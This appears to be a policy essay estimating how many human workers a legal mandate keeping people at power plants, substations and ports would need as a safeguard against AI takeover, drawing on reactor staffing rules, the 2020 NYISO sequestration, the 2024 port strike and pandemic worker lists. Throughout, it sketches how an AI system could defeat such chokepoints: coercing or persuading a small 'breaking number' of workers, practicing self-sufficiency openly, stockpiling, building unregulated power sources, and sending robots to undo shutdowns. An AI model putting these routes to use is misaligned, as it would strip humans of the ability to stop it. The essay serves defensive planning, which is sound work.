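# How many workers human chokepoints against AI takeover would require

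## Why the number of human workers matters to AI takeover

AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against people's will. Most work on preventing it deals with software, by training AI systems not to seek such control and catching the ones that do. Another kind of safeguard relies on the physical infrastructure AI needs. AI systems run on chips, the chips run on electricity, and people still operate the power plants, repair the lines and make the spare parts. As long as they do, an AI system seeking takeover depends on their work.

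A human chokepoint is a step in a physical process that AI systems depend on and that cannot happen unless people do it or approve it. Restarting a power plant after a fault is a chokepoint if only a human crew can do it. Many chokepoints exist today because nobody has built a machine that does the job cheaply enough, and they will disappear as robots improve. The proposal is therefore to preserve some of them through mandates, which are legal rules that people must do certain work or approve certain actions.

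Critics reply that countries with shrinking workforces cannot spare the workers for such a mandate. A country short of nurses, for example, will not want to hold technicians in jobs that a machine could do. The strength of this demographic objection depends almost entirely on how many workers the mandate needs. Ten thousand would be a tiny share of a large country's workforce, but ten million would be a substantial one.

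### What AI systems need people for

Data centers, the buildings that house the chips, draw their electricity from a grid, and people run the power plants that supply it. People also have to make and install replacements when grid parts break. The chips need replacing too. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation, lasts about five to seven years. Making a new one requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step and steps spread across the world.

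Losing power affects an AI system much faster than losing chip factories, which matters when choosing where to put a chokepoint. A system that loses power stops at once, or when its backup generators run out of fuel. One that loses its chip factories declines over years as its old GPUs fail, and it can use that time to look for another way to keep running.

Heninger also points out that much of the know-how in chipmaking is in the heads of engineers, who pass it on by apprenticeship, and that rival firms have struggled to copy it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate this in a joint interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They consider what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished while the machines and textbooks stayed. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies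 will train AI systems on exactly this knowledge because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could relearn the trade by reading, trying and failing. Both of her answers are about future systems, and neither disputes that the knowledge is in human heads now.

AI systems would stop depending on human workers once they became self-sufficient. Cotra's essay *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to direct robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power infrastructure, chips and buildings. To grow, they might at first need only better software, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Later they would have to mine high-purity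 quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for exhausted materials and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms.

This definition is useful for thinking about mandates because it depends on deployment as well as ability. Cotra considers a world in which AI systems could run the whole chain but people have kept the building and maintenance of power plants for themselves. If everyone in that world died, the systems might not manage to build and deploy the robots they needed in time, though she allows that they might find a creative solution. A mandate relies on this delay. It keeps robots out of the plants, so that they are not already there when a takeover is attempted, but it does not make AI systems less capable.

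Cotra doubts that such a gap would last. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own operations, and she is skeptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capability exists. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of early 2026 and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median guess of fifty years. If Lee is right, a mandate would impose little burden and have little effect for decades, because nobody could yet do what it forbids. On Cotra's timeline, legislators would have to pass it soon, against companies with a strong interest in stopping it.

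### The argument that an AI which removed people too early would doom itself

Heninger wrote his essay in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, who in 2022 likened losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead at the same moment. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone while people still ran the grid and made the GPUs would destroy the system that kept it running. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to survive, because it cannot pursue those goals after it shuts down, so it should not kill everyone until it knows that it can manage without people.

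Heninger says an AI might be able to work out the necessary skills by itself, but it could not be confident of that without trying, and until then it would be staking its whole future on untested skills. Good robot hands would help but would not guarantee that it could learn them, since most people have good hands and still find particular trades hard to learn.

One objection is that the AI would practice first. Heninger answers that people would notice, because it is much easier to tell whether a very intelligent system is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid than whether it is lying about its aims. This answer is stronger if an AI-run factory would look alarming. But if Cotra is right about the race to automate, the AI will practice openly, on commercial contracts and with the owners' approval, and nobody will think of it as a rehearsal. A law requiring human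 crews would restore some of the alarm, because a plant running without one would be evidence that something had gone wrong.

A further objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger grants that it might have no long-term goals, but observes that it would then also have less reason to seize power. He concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI could do the same. Dependence on workers also deters only an AI that plans ahead. One reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI), described a fairly weak system that seizes a large share of computing, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. Later it needs maintenance, and no one is left to do it.

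The number of workers matters most for the remaining objection, which is that an AI could enslave or persuade the people whose skills it needs and keep them at work until it had acquired those skills itself. Heninger replies that the AI would have to secure the cooperation of all the relevant people, which seems significantly harder than winning over a smaller and less scattered group. I would give this reply weight only to the extent that the relevant people are numerous and scattered. It is strong if there are tens of millions of them across dozens of countries, but close to worthless if there are four hundred, all employed by one company.

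Other readers on LessWrong thought the essay missed the point. One wrote that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence beforehand. Another suggested that an AI might find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or might own enough automated industry to have years to learn the rest. This reader expected that the easiest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. These are fair criticisms of Heninger's title, but they weaken the case for chokepoints less, because in each of them the AI either ends its dependence on people before getting rid of them or keeps some of them on. The disagreement is over how long the dependence would last and whether anyone would notice it ending.

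### What chokepoints cannot stop

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. So workers at a chokepoint protect against takeover only if they are able and willing to stop work.

Some catastrophes also need very few workers. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economist Noah Smith expects AI to need human agents in the physical world for years to come, so he worries less about robot armies. His greatest fear is a terrorist who uses AI to design a set of lethal viruses and to hack automated laboratories into producing them. He also describes AI causing starvation by shutting down the software that runs farm machinery. A human crew at a power station would not prevent either catastrophe. A mandate for human workers in most countries might not be enough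 either. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI takes over a single country, builds its robots there, and only then releases biological weapons.

### Three different numbers

Arguments about staffing tend to slide between three quantities, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from the sliding.

Current dependence is the number of people whose work AI systems need today. In her interview with Lee, Cotra guessed that it is tens of millions. Lee did not object, though the two disagree sharply about how far the number could fall. Cotra wants a detailed map of the machines, power plants and human bodies needed to sustain an AI population of millions, and she would like to track the number of people needed over time. She also expects a period in which people still do odd tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable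 they are.

The mandate's headcount is the number of people the law would require employers to keep on. It can be far smaller than the number of workers AI systems currently depend on, because in principle the mandate only has to reserve for humans one step that AI systems cannot skip, at every site where they could get that step done. It does not have to cover every miner and truck driver whose work eventually reaches a data center.

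The breaking number is how many of those workers an AI would have to win over, coerce or replace for the mandate to fail. Suppose a law requires 50 workers at each of 500 power plants, 25,000 in all. If an AI needs only ten of the plants to keep its data centers running, the breaking number is at most 500. Spare capacity makes a grid more reliable, but it also lowers the breaking number because the AI can do without more of the plants. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra wants to know whether AI needs a million humans, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because if it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

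The demographic objection concerns only the headcount. A critic who treats Cotra's tens of millions as the number of workers a mandate would require is using the wrong number. A supporter who concludes from a small headcount that the mandate is a good one makes the same mistake, because a small headcount means the breaking number must also be small.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many workers a chokepoint mandate would require. Cotra's figure of tens of millions describes dependence on human workers, and neither Heninger nor Smith gives a figure. An estimate therefore has to start from the posts humans would have to fill.

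### How to count the workers

A post is one position that must be filled during the hours the mandate sets, whoever is on shift. The calculation is then short:

**Workers = (sites × posts per site × people per post × coverage factor) + reserve**

Sites are the plants, substations, ports or factories that the law covers. People per post is normally one, or two where the rule requires a second person to be present or agree. The coverage factor is the number of employees needed to keep one post filled day and night. The reserve covers what ordinary rosters leave out, such as trainees who cannot yet work alone, unfilled vacancies and emergencies.

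The coverage factor, the number of workers needed to keep one position filled, is about five for a position that must be staffed at all times. A week has 168 hours. After leave, public holidays, sickness and training, a reasonable estimate is that someone on a 40-hour contract works 33 to 36 hours in an average week. Dividing 168 by 36 gives 4.7, and dividing it by 33 gives 5.1. A position staffed only during a 40-hour working week needs about 1.2 workers, so the choice of hours alone changes the headcount roughly fourfold.

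Staffing one post around the clock takes about five workers, though the number varies by country. The scheduling company soon.works starts its American calculation from 261 weekdays in 2026 and subtracts 10 public holidays, 2.9 days of average sickness absence and 3 days of training. That leaves 245.1 days, or 1,961 hours, per worker. Dividing the 8,766 hours in an average year by 1,961 gives 4.47 workers per post. This is a minimum because the calculation includes no paid annual leave, which American law doesn't guarantee. Twenty days of leave would raise the number to about 4.9. In the company's comparison of 17 countries, *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, France has the highest number, 6.15, mostly because of its 35-hour week and 25 days of leave. The comparison omits Japan and South Korea, two of the countries where the demographic objection should be strongest, because it lacks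 national sickness data for them.

Prison administrators have done this arithmetic for decades. In *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, a manual produced for the US Department of Justice, Liebert and Miller (2001) tell managers to calculate the hours each employee is actually available in a year, and they list failure to do so among the causes of chronic overtime. They also refuse to recommend any ratio of staff to inmates, because layout and working methods differ too much for one ratio to fit every jail, even among jails of the same size. Rules of thumb such as workers per megawatt should be treated with the same caution. The coverage factor is known to within about 20 percent in most rich countries, but the number of posts per site can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on what the law requires the workers to do. Nearly all the uncertainty in an estimate comes from the number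 of posts per site and the number of sites.

Two hypothetical cases, both with a coverage factor of five, show how widely the number of workers could vary. A law covering 1,000 sites, with two posts per site and two people per post, would require 20,000 workers, or 25,000 with a 25% reserve. A law covering 10,000 sites, with twenty posts per site and one person per post, would require 1 million workers, or 1.25 million with the same reserve.

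The civilian labor force of the United States, which is everyone working or looking for work outside the armed forces, was 170.5 million in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The smaller hypothetical mandate would take 0.015 percent of that labor force and the larger one 0.7 percent. One percent would fill about 341,000 posts around the clock, with no reserve. Over the twelve months to November 2026, the American labor force shrank by about a million people, which is some forty times the staff of the smaller mandate and a little less than the staff of the larger. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports projections by the International Labour Organization of 186 million unemployed people worldwide and an unemployment rate of 4.9 percent, which together imply a global labor force of about 3.8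 billion.

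## The case that a small number of workers would be enough

The case for a small mandate is that the law needs to reserve only one step for humans, as long as AI systems cannot skip it. For example, electricity reaches a data center only if someone or something supplies the fuel, runs the power plant and keeps the lines connected. Machines could do nearly all of this work as long as a few people remained at each place where the reserved step happens.

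### Choosing the step

A process made of successive steps can go no faster than its slowest step:

**Output ≤ the smallest of (capacity of step 1, capacity of step 2, ..., capacity of the last step)**

If any one of these capacities falls to zero, so does the output. But most steps happen at many sites, and a step's capacity is the total across its sites, so the mandate has to cover all of them. The smallest mandate therefore covers the step with the fewest sites, provided that AI systems cannot do without that step.

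Suppose a country's data centers draw on 1,000 power plants. Some of the plants burn fuel from 200 depots, and 5,000 substations carry the electricity onward. With two people always present at each site and a coverage factor of five, a mandate would need 2,000 workers at the depots, 10,000 at the power plants or 50,000 at the substations. Covering all three steps would take 62,000. The power plants are a better choice than the depots, even though they need more workers, because no electricity enters the grid without them. Solar, wind and hydroelectric plants do not use the depots, and the plants that do can keep fuel in stock. The law would have to treat a data center's own generators as power plants too.

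### The two people in a reactor control room

The United States already has a rule of this kind for nuclear reactors, though regulators wrote it for safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* attaches staffing conditions to the operating license of every power reactor. Whenever a reactor is running, a person with a senior operator's license must be in the control room and another licensed operator must be at the controls, so the control room needs at least two licensed people.

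Only licensed operators may handle the reactor's controls. Plant staff may use other equipment that affects the reactor's power level only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. This is close to what a chokepoint mandate would need, because it gives one person a veto over work that others do. Under such a mandate, a robot could turn a valve only with the operator's consent.

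The NRC introduced the current staffing levels in 1983 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the earlier rules required one operator at the controls and a senior operator who could be on call. The guidance also refers reviewers to a standard of at least five shift rotations of licensed staff, which fits the coverage factor of about five.

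With two people in the control room and five rotations, each reactor needs ten licensed operators. The NRC counts 94 commercial reactors at 56 sites, so 940 people could fill the control-room minimum at all of them. The actual workforce is larger, partly because the rules also set a minimum for licensed staff across each site. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* page, last updated in June 2025, lists about 3,600 active operators. So 0.002 percent of the American labor force operates the reactors that generate about 19 percent of the country's electricity.

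The reactor staffing rule would need changes before it could protect against AI takeover. A company that ran a reactor with an empty control room could lose its license, but the rule does not physically prevent the reactor from running, and losing the license would not deter an AI system in the middle of a takeover.

Crew size also depends on how much work the operators have, and better automation reduces that work. Newer licensing rules, called Part 53, let companies propose their own minimum crews, and a staffing plan may describe running several sites from one control room. For one class of new plant, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and leaves the company to explain how it will provide them. This is reasonable if reactor safety is the only concern. A mandate meant to prevent AI takeover would have to fix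 the crew size on grounds other than workload, or the crew would shrink as automation improved.

### How many people run the rest of the grid

Other power plants, and the grid that connects them, also have few operators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives these estimates for May 2025:

| Occupation | Workers in the US | Share of the labor force |
|---|---|---|
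| Nuclear power reactor operators | 5,150 | 0.003% |
| Power distributors and dispatchers | 8,520 | 0.005% |
| Other power plant operators | 29,320 | 0.017% |
| All three | 42,980 | 0.025% |

The total differs slightly from the sum because of rounding. The nuclear figure is higher than the NRC's because the bureau estimates employment from a survey of employers, while the NRC counts active licenses. Fewer than 9,000 dispatchers direct the flow of electricity from plants to users for the whole country. The United States has about 80 registered nurses for every person in the three occupations combined.

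These people already do the jobs in question, so a mandate that reserved the jobs for humans would at first require no additional workers.

### The isolated control rooms of 2020

In March 2020 the companies that run electricity grids had to decide which employees they could least do without during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they gave special protection to the control rooms. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which manages the state's grid, went furthest. Its *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 volunteers moved into its two control centers on March 23 and lived there for eight weeks, sleeping in trailers. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. The group at the main center worked nights, and the one at the backup center worked days.

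Seven of the NYISO volunteers were on duty at any one time, working 12-hour shifts, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. The grid they controlled served nearly 20 million people. If all seven were operators, NYISO had 4.4 operators for each position, which is close to the usual number for round-the-clock coverage even though the operators lived at work.

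The operators monitored the grid and directed what happened on it. Demand was unusually low during the lockdown, with peaks of around 15,000 megawatts. When demand falls and power plants stay online, voltage can rise too far, so the operators had to concentrate on keeping it within safe limits. They could not leave the two sites, so they repaired no lines, ran no power plants and delivered no fuel. They also depended on outside deliveries, and lived on frozen pot pies and macaroni and cheese for the first few days because of supply problems.

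Other grid operators took milder measures. PJM, which covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, began moving its control-room staff to two 12-hour shifts and arranged handovers so the crews did not meet, Power Magazine reported. California's operator isolated critical employees at its control centers. NYISO was the only grid operator that had announced it would house staff on site when Greentech Media published *New York's Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live*.

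The NYISO total of 37 leaves out the utilities' own control rooms. One utility, National Grid, kept about 200 control-center employees at work for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*. So more than 37 people controlled New York's electricity that spring, and probably hundreds did.

The test was also fairly easy, because it lasted only eight weeks, demand was light, and the volunteers were experienced. More importantly, it tested whether a small crew could keep the grid running, whereas a mandate depends on whether a small crew could stop it. If the NYISO operators had walked out, the power plants would have kept generating, at least for a while. Strikes are better evidence of whether a small crew could stop the grid.

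### How strikers stopped the ports

On October 1, 2024, the 45,000 dockworkers of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike on the US East and Gulf coasts. The strike stopped container and vehicle handling at 36 ports (Chirls, *Port strike ends on third day (updated)*, 2024). *The Port Strike's Effect on Maritime Commerce* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that these coasts handled 60 percent of the containers that passed through American seaports in 2022. By the second day, at least 45 container ships were waiting at anchor, up from three before the strike, according to Maritime Professional's *East Coast Port Strike Ends*.

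The strike ended on its third day with a tentative agreement on what Chirls called a hefty wage increase. The union suspended the strike until January 15 so the two sides could negotiate the remaining issues (Krisher 2024, *Dockworkers' union to suspend strike until 2025*). About one American worker in 3,800 had been on strike.

The strikers had to stop all the ports at once, as an accident earlier that year shows. In March 2024 a bridge collapse closed the port of Baltimore, the country's largest for car imports and exports, and carmakers diverted their cars to Brunswick, Charleston and New York. In October those ports were on strike too. A mandate that covered only some of the sites at its chosen step would have the same weakness as closing one port, because the work could move to the other sites.

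Importers could still land some goods on the West Coast and send them across the country by rail, though the Congressional Research Service thought this could cost too much for cheaper cargo. Air freight made sense only for products with a high value for their weight. GPUs are such products, so a dock strike would probably do little to keep them out. A mandate for human dockworkers would do more to delay steel, heavy machinery and other bulky goods that a data center needs.

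Oil, gas, coal and grain continued to move during the strike, and the union planned to keep serving cruise ships to avoid disrupting the public's travel. The workers could stop one kind of traffic without stopping the rest. This matters for a mandate on electricity, because a crew would find it much easier to act if it could cut power to data centers while leaving it on for hospitals.

Importers had also prepared. Ben Hackett, whose firm works on a port-traffic report for the American retail trade group NRF, said imports had surged in the previous months because companies were stocking up before the strike. Traffic in August was 19.3 percent higher than a year earlier. An AI system that expected a shutdown could stockpile fuel and spare parts in the same way. The strike is good evidence that a small share of the workforce can stop a flow of goods within hours, but it was too short to show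 how long customers with full warehouses could manage without new deliveries.

### Coal, oil and the value of position

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave workers political power because of how it was produced and transported. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries took most of their energy from a few coalfields and sent it along railways and canals to ports, factories and cities. Workers in the mines and at the main junctions could slow or cut off a whole country's energy. Mitchell thinks this mattered more than class feeling, because workers had long had demands but no effective way to make the powerful listen.

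*Carbon Democracy* (2011) credits this power with helping workers win the vote, the right to form unions and the eight-hour day. It also describes how a single operator could disable a steam locomotive, which could deliver about three megawatts. The leader of the French railwaymen's union said in 1895 that two pennies' worth of a certain substance was enough to disable one.

Mitchell's best example of a small group comes from an uprising in Iraq in 1948. Oil workers shut down the K3 pumping station, where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided into branches to Haifa and Tripoli. The station also supplied gasoline to other pumping stations, and the workers posted guards to keep any from leaving the site. They held the station for two weeks. The company then surrounded it with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. The workers left to march on Baghdad, and the police trapped them on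 the way.

Most of the coal strikes involved far more people. When miners in England and Wales struck in March 1890, 260,000 men, women and children stopped work. Mitchell's article describes "large numbers of workers" at the junctions, while his book describes "specialised bodies of workers", and Columbia News, summarizing his argument, mentions the sheer number of people the coal industry needed. His history supports the claim that a worker's position matters, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a few workers in the right position are enough, because the coal workers usually had both position and numbers. Large numbers also make strikers harder to replace, and the US government was able to replace its striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

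Mitchell's account of how coal workers lost their power is a warning for anyone designing a mandate. Coal usually traveled along a network with branches at each end and one main channel between them, so it had several chokepoints. Oil needed fewer workers for the same energy, and it could take many routes. If a strike closed one source, tanker companies could send their ships to another. Mitchell compares this to an electrical grid, where the flow switches paths to avoid a blockage. Workers at a single substation would therefore have little power over a well-connected grid, while workers at every plant that feeds it would have a great deal.

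Governments also built the new routes on purpose. The United States helped pay for Western Europe's switch from coal to oil after the Second World War, and Mitchell presents weakening the coal miners as one of the aims. Oil's share of Western Europe's energy rose from 10 percent in 1948 to almost a third by 1960. AI companies could similarly get around a mandate by building a kind of power supply that the law did not mention. A small mandate would have to cover new sources of electricity as they appeared, which would add sites over time.

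### A mandate for 10,000 people

Keeping two people present at all times at each of the 1,000 power plants in the earlier example, with five workers per position, would require 1,000 × 2 × 5 = 10,000 workers, or about 0.006 percent of the American labor force. A 25 percent reserve would bring the total to 12,500. At a power dispatcher's average pay of $111,320 a year, wages for the 10,000 would come to about $1.1 billion a year.

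The United States already employs more than four times as many operators and dispatchers as the chokepoints would require. They are not all in the right places, and some would need retraining, but the country would not have to create a new profession.

The choice of 1,000 sites is arbitrary, so the table varies the number of sites while keeping two people at each site and a coverage factor of five.

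| Sites | Workers | Share of the US labor force |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.006% |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.59% |

Even if there were twenty times as many sites as estimated, the mandate would require only about one worker in 850. To show that the country cannot spare the workers, a critic would have to argue that there are a very large number of sites or that each site needs many more than two people.

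### The workers outside the control room

The obvious reason to want more people is that a control room cannot run a grid by itself, so counting only the people in it can seem misleading. While the NYISO operators were living in their trailers, thousands of other people were running power plants and repairing lines. *COVID-19 and the Power Sector*, from the trade group IPPNY, reports NYISO's view that power plant staff across the state were crucial to reliability, and says NYISO would support exempting them from any travel restrictions. Nationally, WageDex's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers Salary*, which republishes federal data, lists 131,070 power-line workers, about 15 for every dispatcher. They in turn depend on fuel suppliers, truck drivers and the rest of the essential workers, who number in the tens of millions.

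How many workers a mandate must cover depends on its purpose. To prevent AI systems from keeping the electricity on without people, it only needs to cover workers who can stop one necessary step. Two people per plant would be far too few if the aim were for people to keep the electricity on without any help from AI, because that would also take line workers and fuel suppliers. In the podcast *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm, Sequestering Operators*, NYISO's head of operations compared grid operators to pilots, without whom planes cannot fly. An airline also needs mechanics and fuel crews, but a plane stays at the gate if its pilots refuse to take off. By the same reasoning, even if robots did all the field work in the country, a power plant would stop if its two human operators refused to run it.

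This reply is correct about the headcount, but it holds only if the plant stays stopped. At present, people do most of the physical work outside the control room, so an AI system trying to reverse a shutdown would have to persuade a field crew to help. Once robots do that work, the AI may be able to send one to close the switch that the operators opened. The power to stop the plant then depends on the equipment that enforces the shutdown. It also depends on two people who may go years without having to use that power and may stop paying attention.

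A country that had automated everything except the 10,000 posts might also have nobody left who could run the grid after the AI systems were off. The operators deciding whether to shut the systems down would know this. If a shutdown would leave homes and hospitals without electricity for weeks, they would have a strong reason to delay, and an AI system could rely on their reluctance.

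## The case for crews at every plant, port and depot

The case for a much larger mandate is that requiring 10,000 operators puts people at only one step, and an AI system that found a way around that step would face no other human obstacle. The work that keeps machines running is spread across mines, rail yards, substations and ports, and someone has to be on site when a conveyor jams or a cable breaks. If AI systems need people in all those places, preserving all of that dependence by law would require millions of workers.

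### Why guard more than one step

Suppose an AI has a one in five chance of getting around any single guarded step. If the law guards two steps that it cannot do without, and success at one makes success at the other no more likely, its chance of getting around both is

**0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04**

or one in 25. The staffing costs, meanwhile, only add up. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 power plants and 5,000 substations, guarding both takes 60,000 workers instead of 10,000. Six times the staff would cut the AI's chance of success to a fifth. The benefit is smaller if one trick defeats both steps, and it might. A general-purpose robot that can work in a power plant can probably work in a substation too, and a government that suspends the law suspends it everywhere.

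The better argument for a large mandate is that a rule covering only control rooms lets companies put robots into every other job at the site. Only the law would then keep those robots away from the controls. Reserving repair and maintenance for people as well would preserve the delay that a mandate relies on, because an AI system would still have to get robots to thousands of sites.

### A person at the mine in Chile

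Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would still need in a more automated future. Lee starts from the tasks that robots handle worst, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. A robot may do 99 percent of such a job, but someone has to be there for the remaining 1 percent, and the sites are too far apart for these helpers to live in one area. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there, ready to work. Lee is confident that such cases add up to far more than thousands of people, but he doesn't know whether the total is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

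Cotra had asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society through people like that, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He also argued that an AI that needed only a thousand people could instead use bad robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them.

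Cotra then explained that her thousands of people would work alongside millions of robots. She was thinking of today's almost fully automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still thought thousands was too few.

If robots took over 99 percent of the hours in every job, and people could move freely between jobs, the remaining hours would occupy about 38 million of the world's 3.8 billion workers. That is within Lee's range, though he does not calculate it this way. The number would be higher if people had to wait at each site until the robot needed help, because waiting would also take up their working hours. It would be much lower if robots learned to finish whole jobs, or if AI systems needed only a small part of the economy.

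Cotra expects robots to finish whole jobs, and she thinks general-purpose robots will learn many physical tasks at around the same time, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee expects companies to keep pairing cheap specialized machines with a person who carries the parts over or fixes the robot. He would change his mind if humanoid robots spread quickly. If other robots spread while humanoids stay rare, he would take that as a sign that people still have an essential role.

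Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Someone has to mine the ores and organize the shipping. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do this work too, but her reply doesn't settle where a count of the workers should stop.

Cotra's guess that AI systems need tens of millions of people today isn't based on a calculation. She wants a map of the production chain, which would make a calculation possible by including facts such as how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already is, but no such map exists. The nearest substitutes are the counts of essential workers that governments and researchers made for pandemics.

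### The 2007 survey of critical workers

In May 2006 the US secretaries of health and homeland security asked the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of company executives and local officials, which workers should get scarce vaccines and drugs first in a flu pandemic. The council answered in *Prioritization of Critical Infrastructure for a Pandemic Outbreak in the United States* (2007). It sent out 518 surveys and got 29 percent back. Three sectors accounted for 90 percent of the replies, so the evidence for all the other sectors came from about 15 surveys, plus a workshop, conference calls and federal employment data.

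The council defined critical goods and services by four criteria: they had to be essential to national security, part of systems on which the economy depends, part of systems on which public health depends, and fundamental to privately owned infrastructure. Each sector then sorted its critical workers into as many as three tiers, with its own reasons for the sorting. These are the totals the council gave:

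| Sector | Tier 1 | All tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 7,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Emergency services | 1,998,000 | 1,998,000 |
| Information technology | 693,000 | 2,359,000 |
| Water and wastewater | 608,000 | 608,000 |
| Food and agriculture | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Banking and finance | 417,000 | 1,562,000 |
| Communications | 396,000 | 796,000 |
| Oil and natural gas | 224,000 | 329,000 |
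| Chemicals | 161,000 | 323,000 |
| Postal and shipping | 115,000 | 465,000 |
| Transportation | 100,000 | 198,000 |
| Nuclear | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Electricity, except nuclear | 50,000 | 375,000 |
| Commercial facilities | 42,000 | 84,000 |
| **Total** | **12.4 million** | **16.9 million** |

Health care and emergency services make up 73 percent of Tier 1. Some of the other figures are very rough. The food and agriculture sector could not identify its critical workplaces in advance, so it asked the government to set aside doses for 500,000 people and then for 250,000 more. The sector's own profile calls that total "admittedly contrived". The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2007) offered the totals as a baseline for others to refine in its cover letter to the health secretary.

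The electricity figures are more useful because the sector explained its tiers. Tier 1 workers have skills that are very hard to replace, and if 40 percent of them were absent, the power supply would probably become much less stable. They include operators, substation technicians and the line mechanics who respond to outages. Tier 2 has 75,000 people, including maintenance mechanics and engineers. If 40 percent of them were absent, the electricity supply would be limited but would not stop. Tier 3 adds 250,000 more people, including customer service and accounting staff.

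The industry's list of its most critical people, including field workers, came to 50,000, close to the 43,000 people who work as operators and dispatchers today. This is evidence against the view that field crews must push the number into the millions. But the industry was choosing whom to vaccinate, and nobody suggested that these 50,000 could run the grid by themselves. The council assumed that most employees would still come to work even at the peak of the pandemic.

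Nuclear companies reported the smallest staff that could keep each of the 64 plant sites then operating running for a month or two. The total was 37,000, or nearly 600 per site, including some people who guard spent fuel or make medical isotopes. About ten licensed operators per reactor can meet the federal staffing rules for the control room. The other workers are mechanics, engineers, radiation technicians and guards.

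Refueling takes still more people. Each reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months, and about 1,500 contractors, inspectors and construction workers arrive to refuel and repair it. About 26 reactors refueled each spring and another 26 each fall, so the sector asked for 39,000 more places in Tier 1. Without those workers, a quarter of the country's nuclear capacity could not have restarted.

These figures are good evidence of how far a control-room headcount understates current dependence on human workers, but weaker evidence of how many workers a mandate would need to require. A plant needs its hundreds of mechanics and technicians because no machine can do their work. Once machines can, the number of people at the plant will fall to whatever the law requires, which could be ten or 600.

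The National Infrastructure Advisory Council's survey also showed how hard it would be to draw Cotra's map. Some goods, such as chlorine for water treatment, came from a single business or very few, and such a supplier might make a good chokepoint. But the council struggled to identify all of these suppliers in several sectors, or to trace suppliers two or three steps back. Smaller companies, which might include some of the sole suppliers, were not directly represented in the survey. The replies were clearer about shared needs, with most sectors putting electricity among their top priorities, followed by telecommunications, fuel, transportation and water.

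### The federal list of 2020 and 2021

When states closed workplaces in 2020, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a list of workers who should be able to keep going to work. Version 4.1 of the list appears in *Advisory Memorandum on Ensuring Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers' Ability to Work* (Easterly, 2021). The list was advice, and states could add or remove categories. It covers workers at grid control centers and coal mines, tugboat crews, and the crews who cut back trees along power lines, as well as bicycle repairers, people who look after pets, and park staff.

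The document describes the list as "intended to be overly inclusive", which makes it a poor guide to the minimum number of workers needed. Being inclusive was sensible at the time, because leaving out a vital worker could do far more harm than letting a bicycle repairer go to work.

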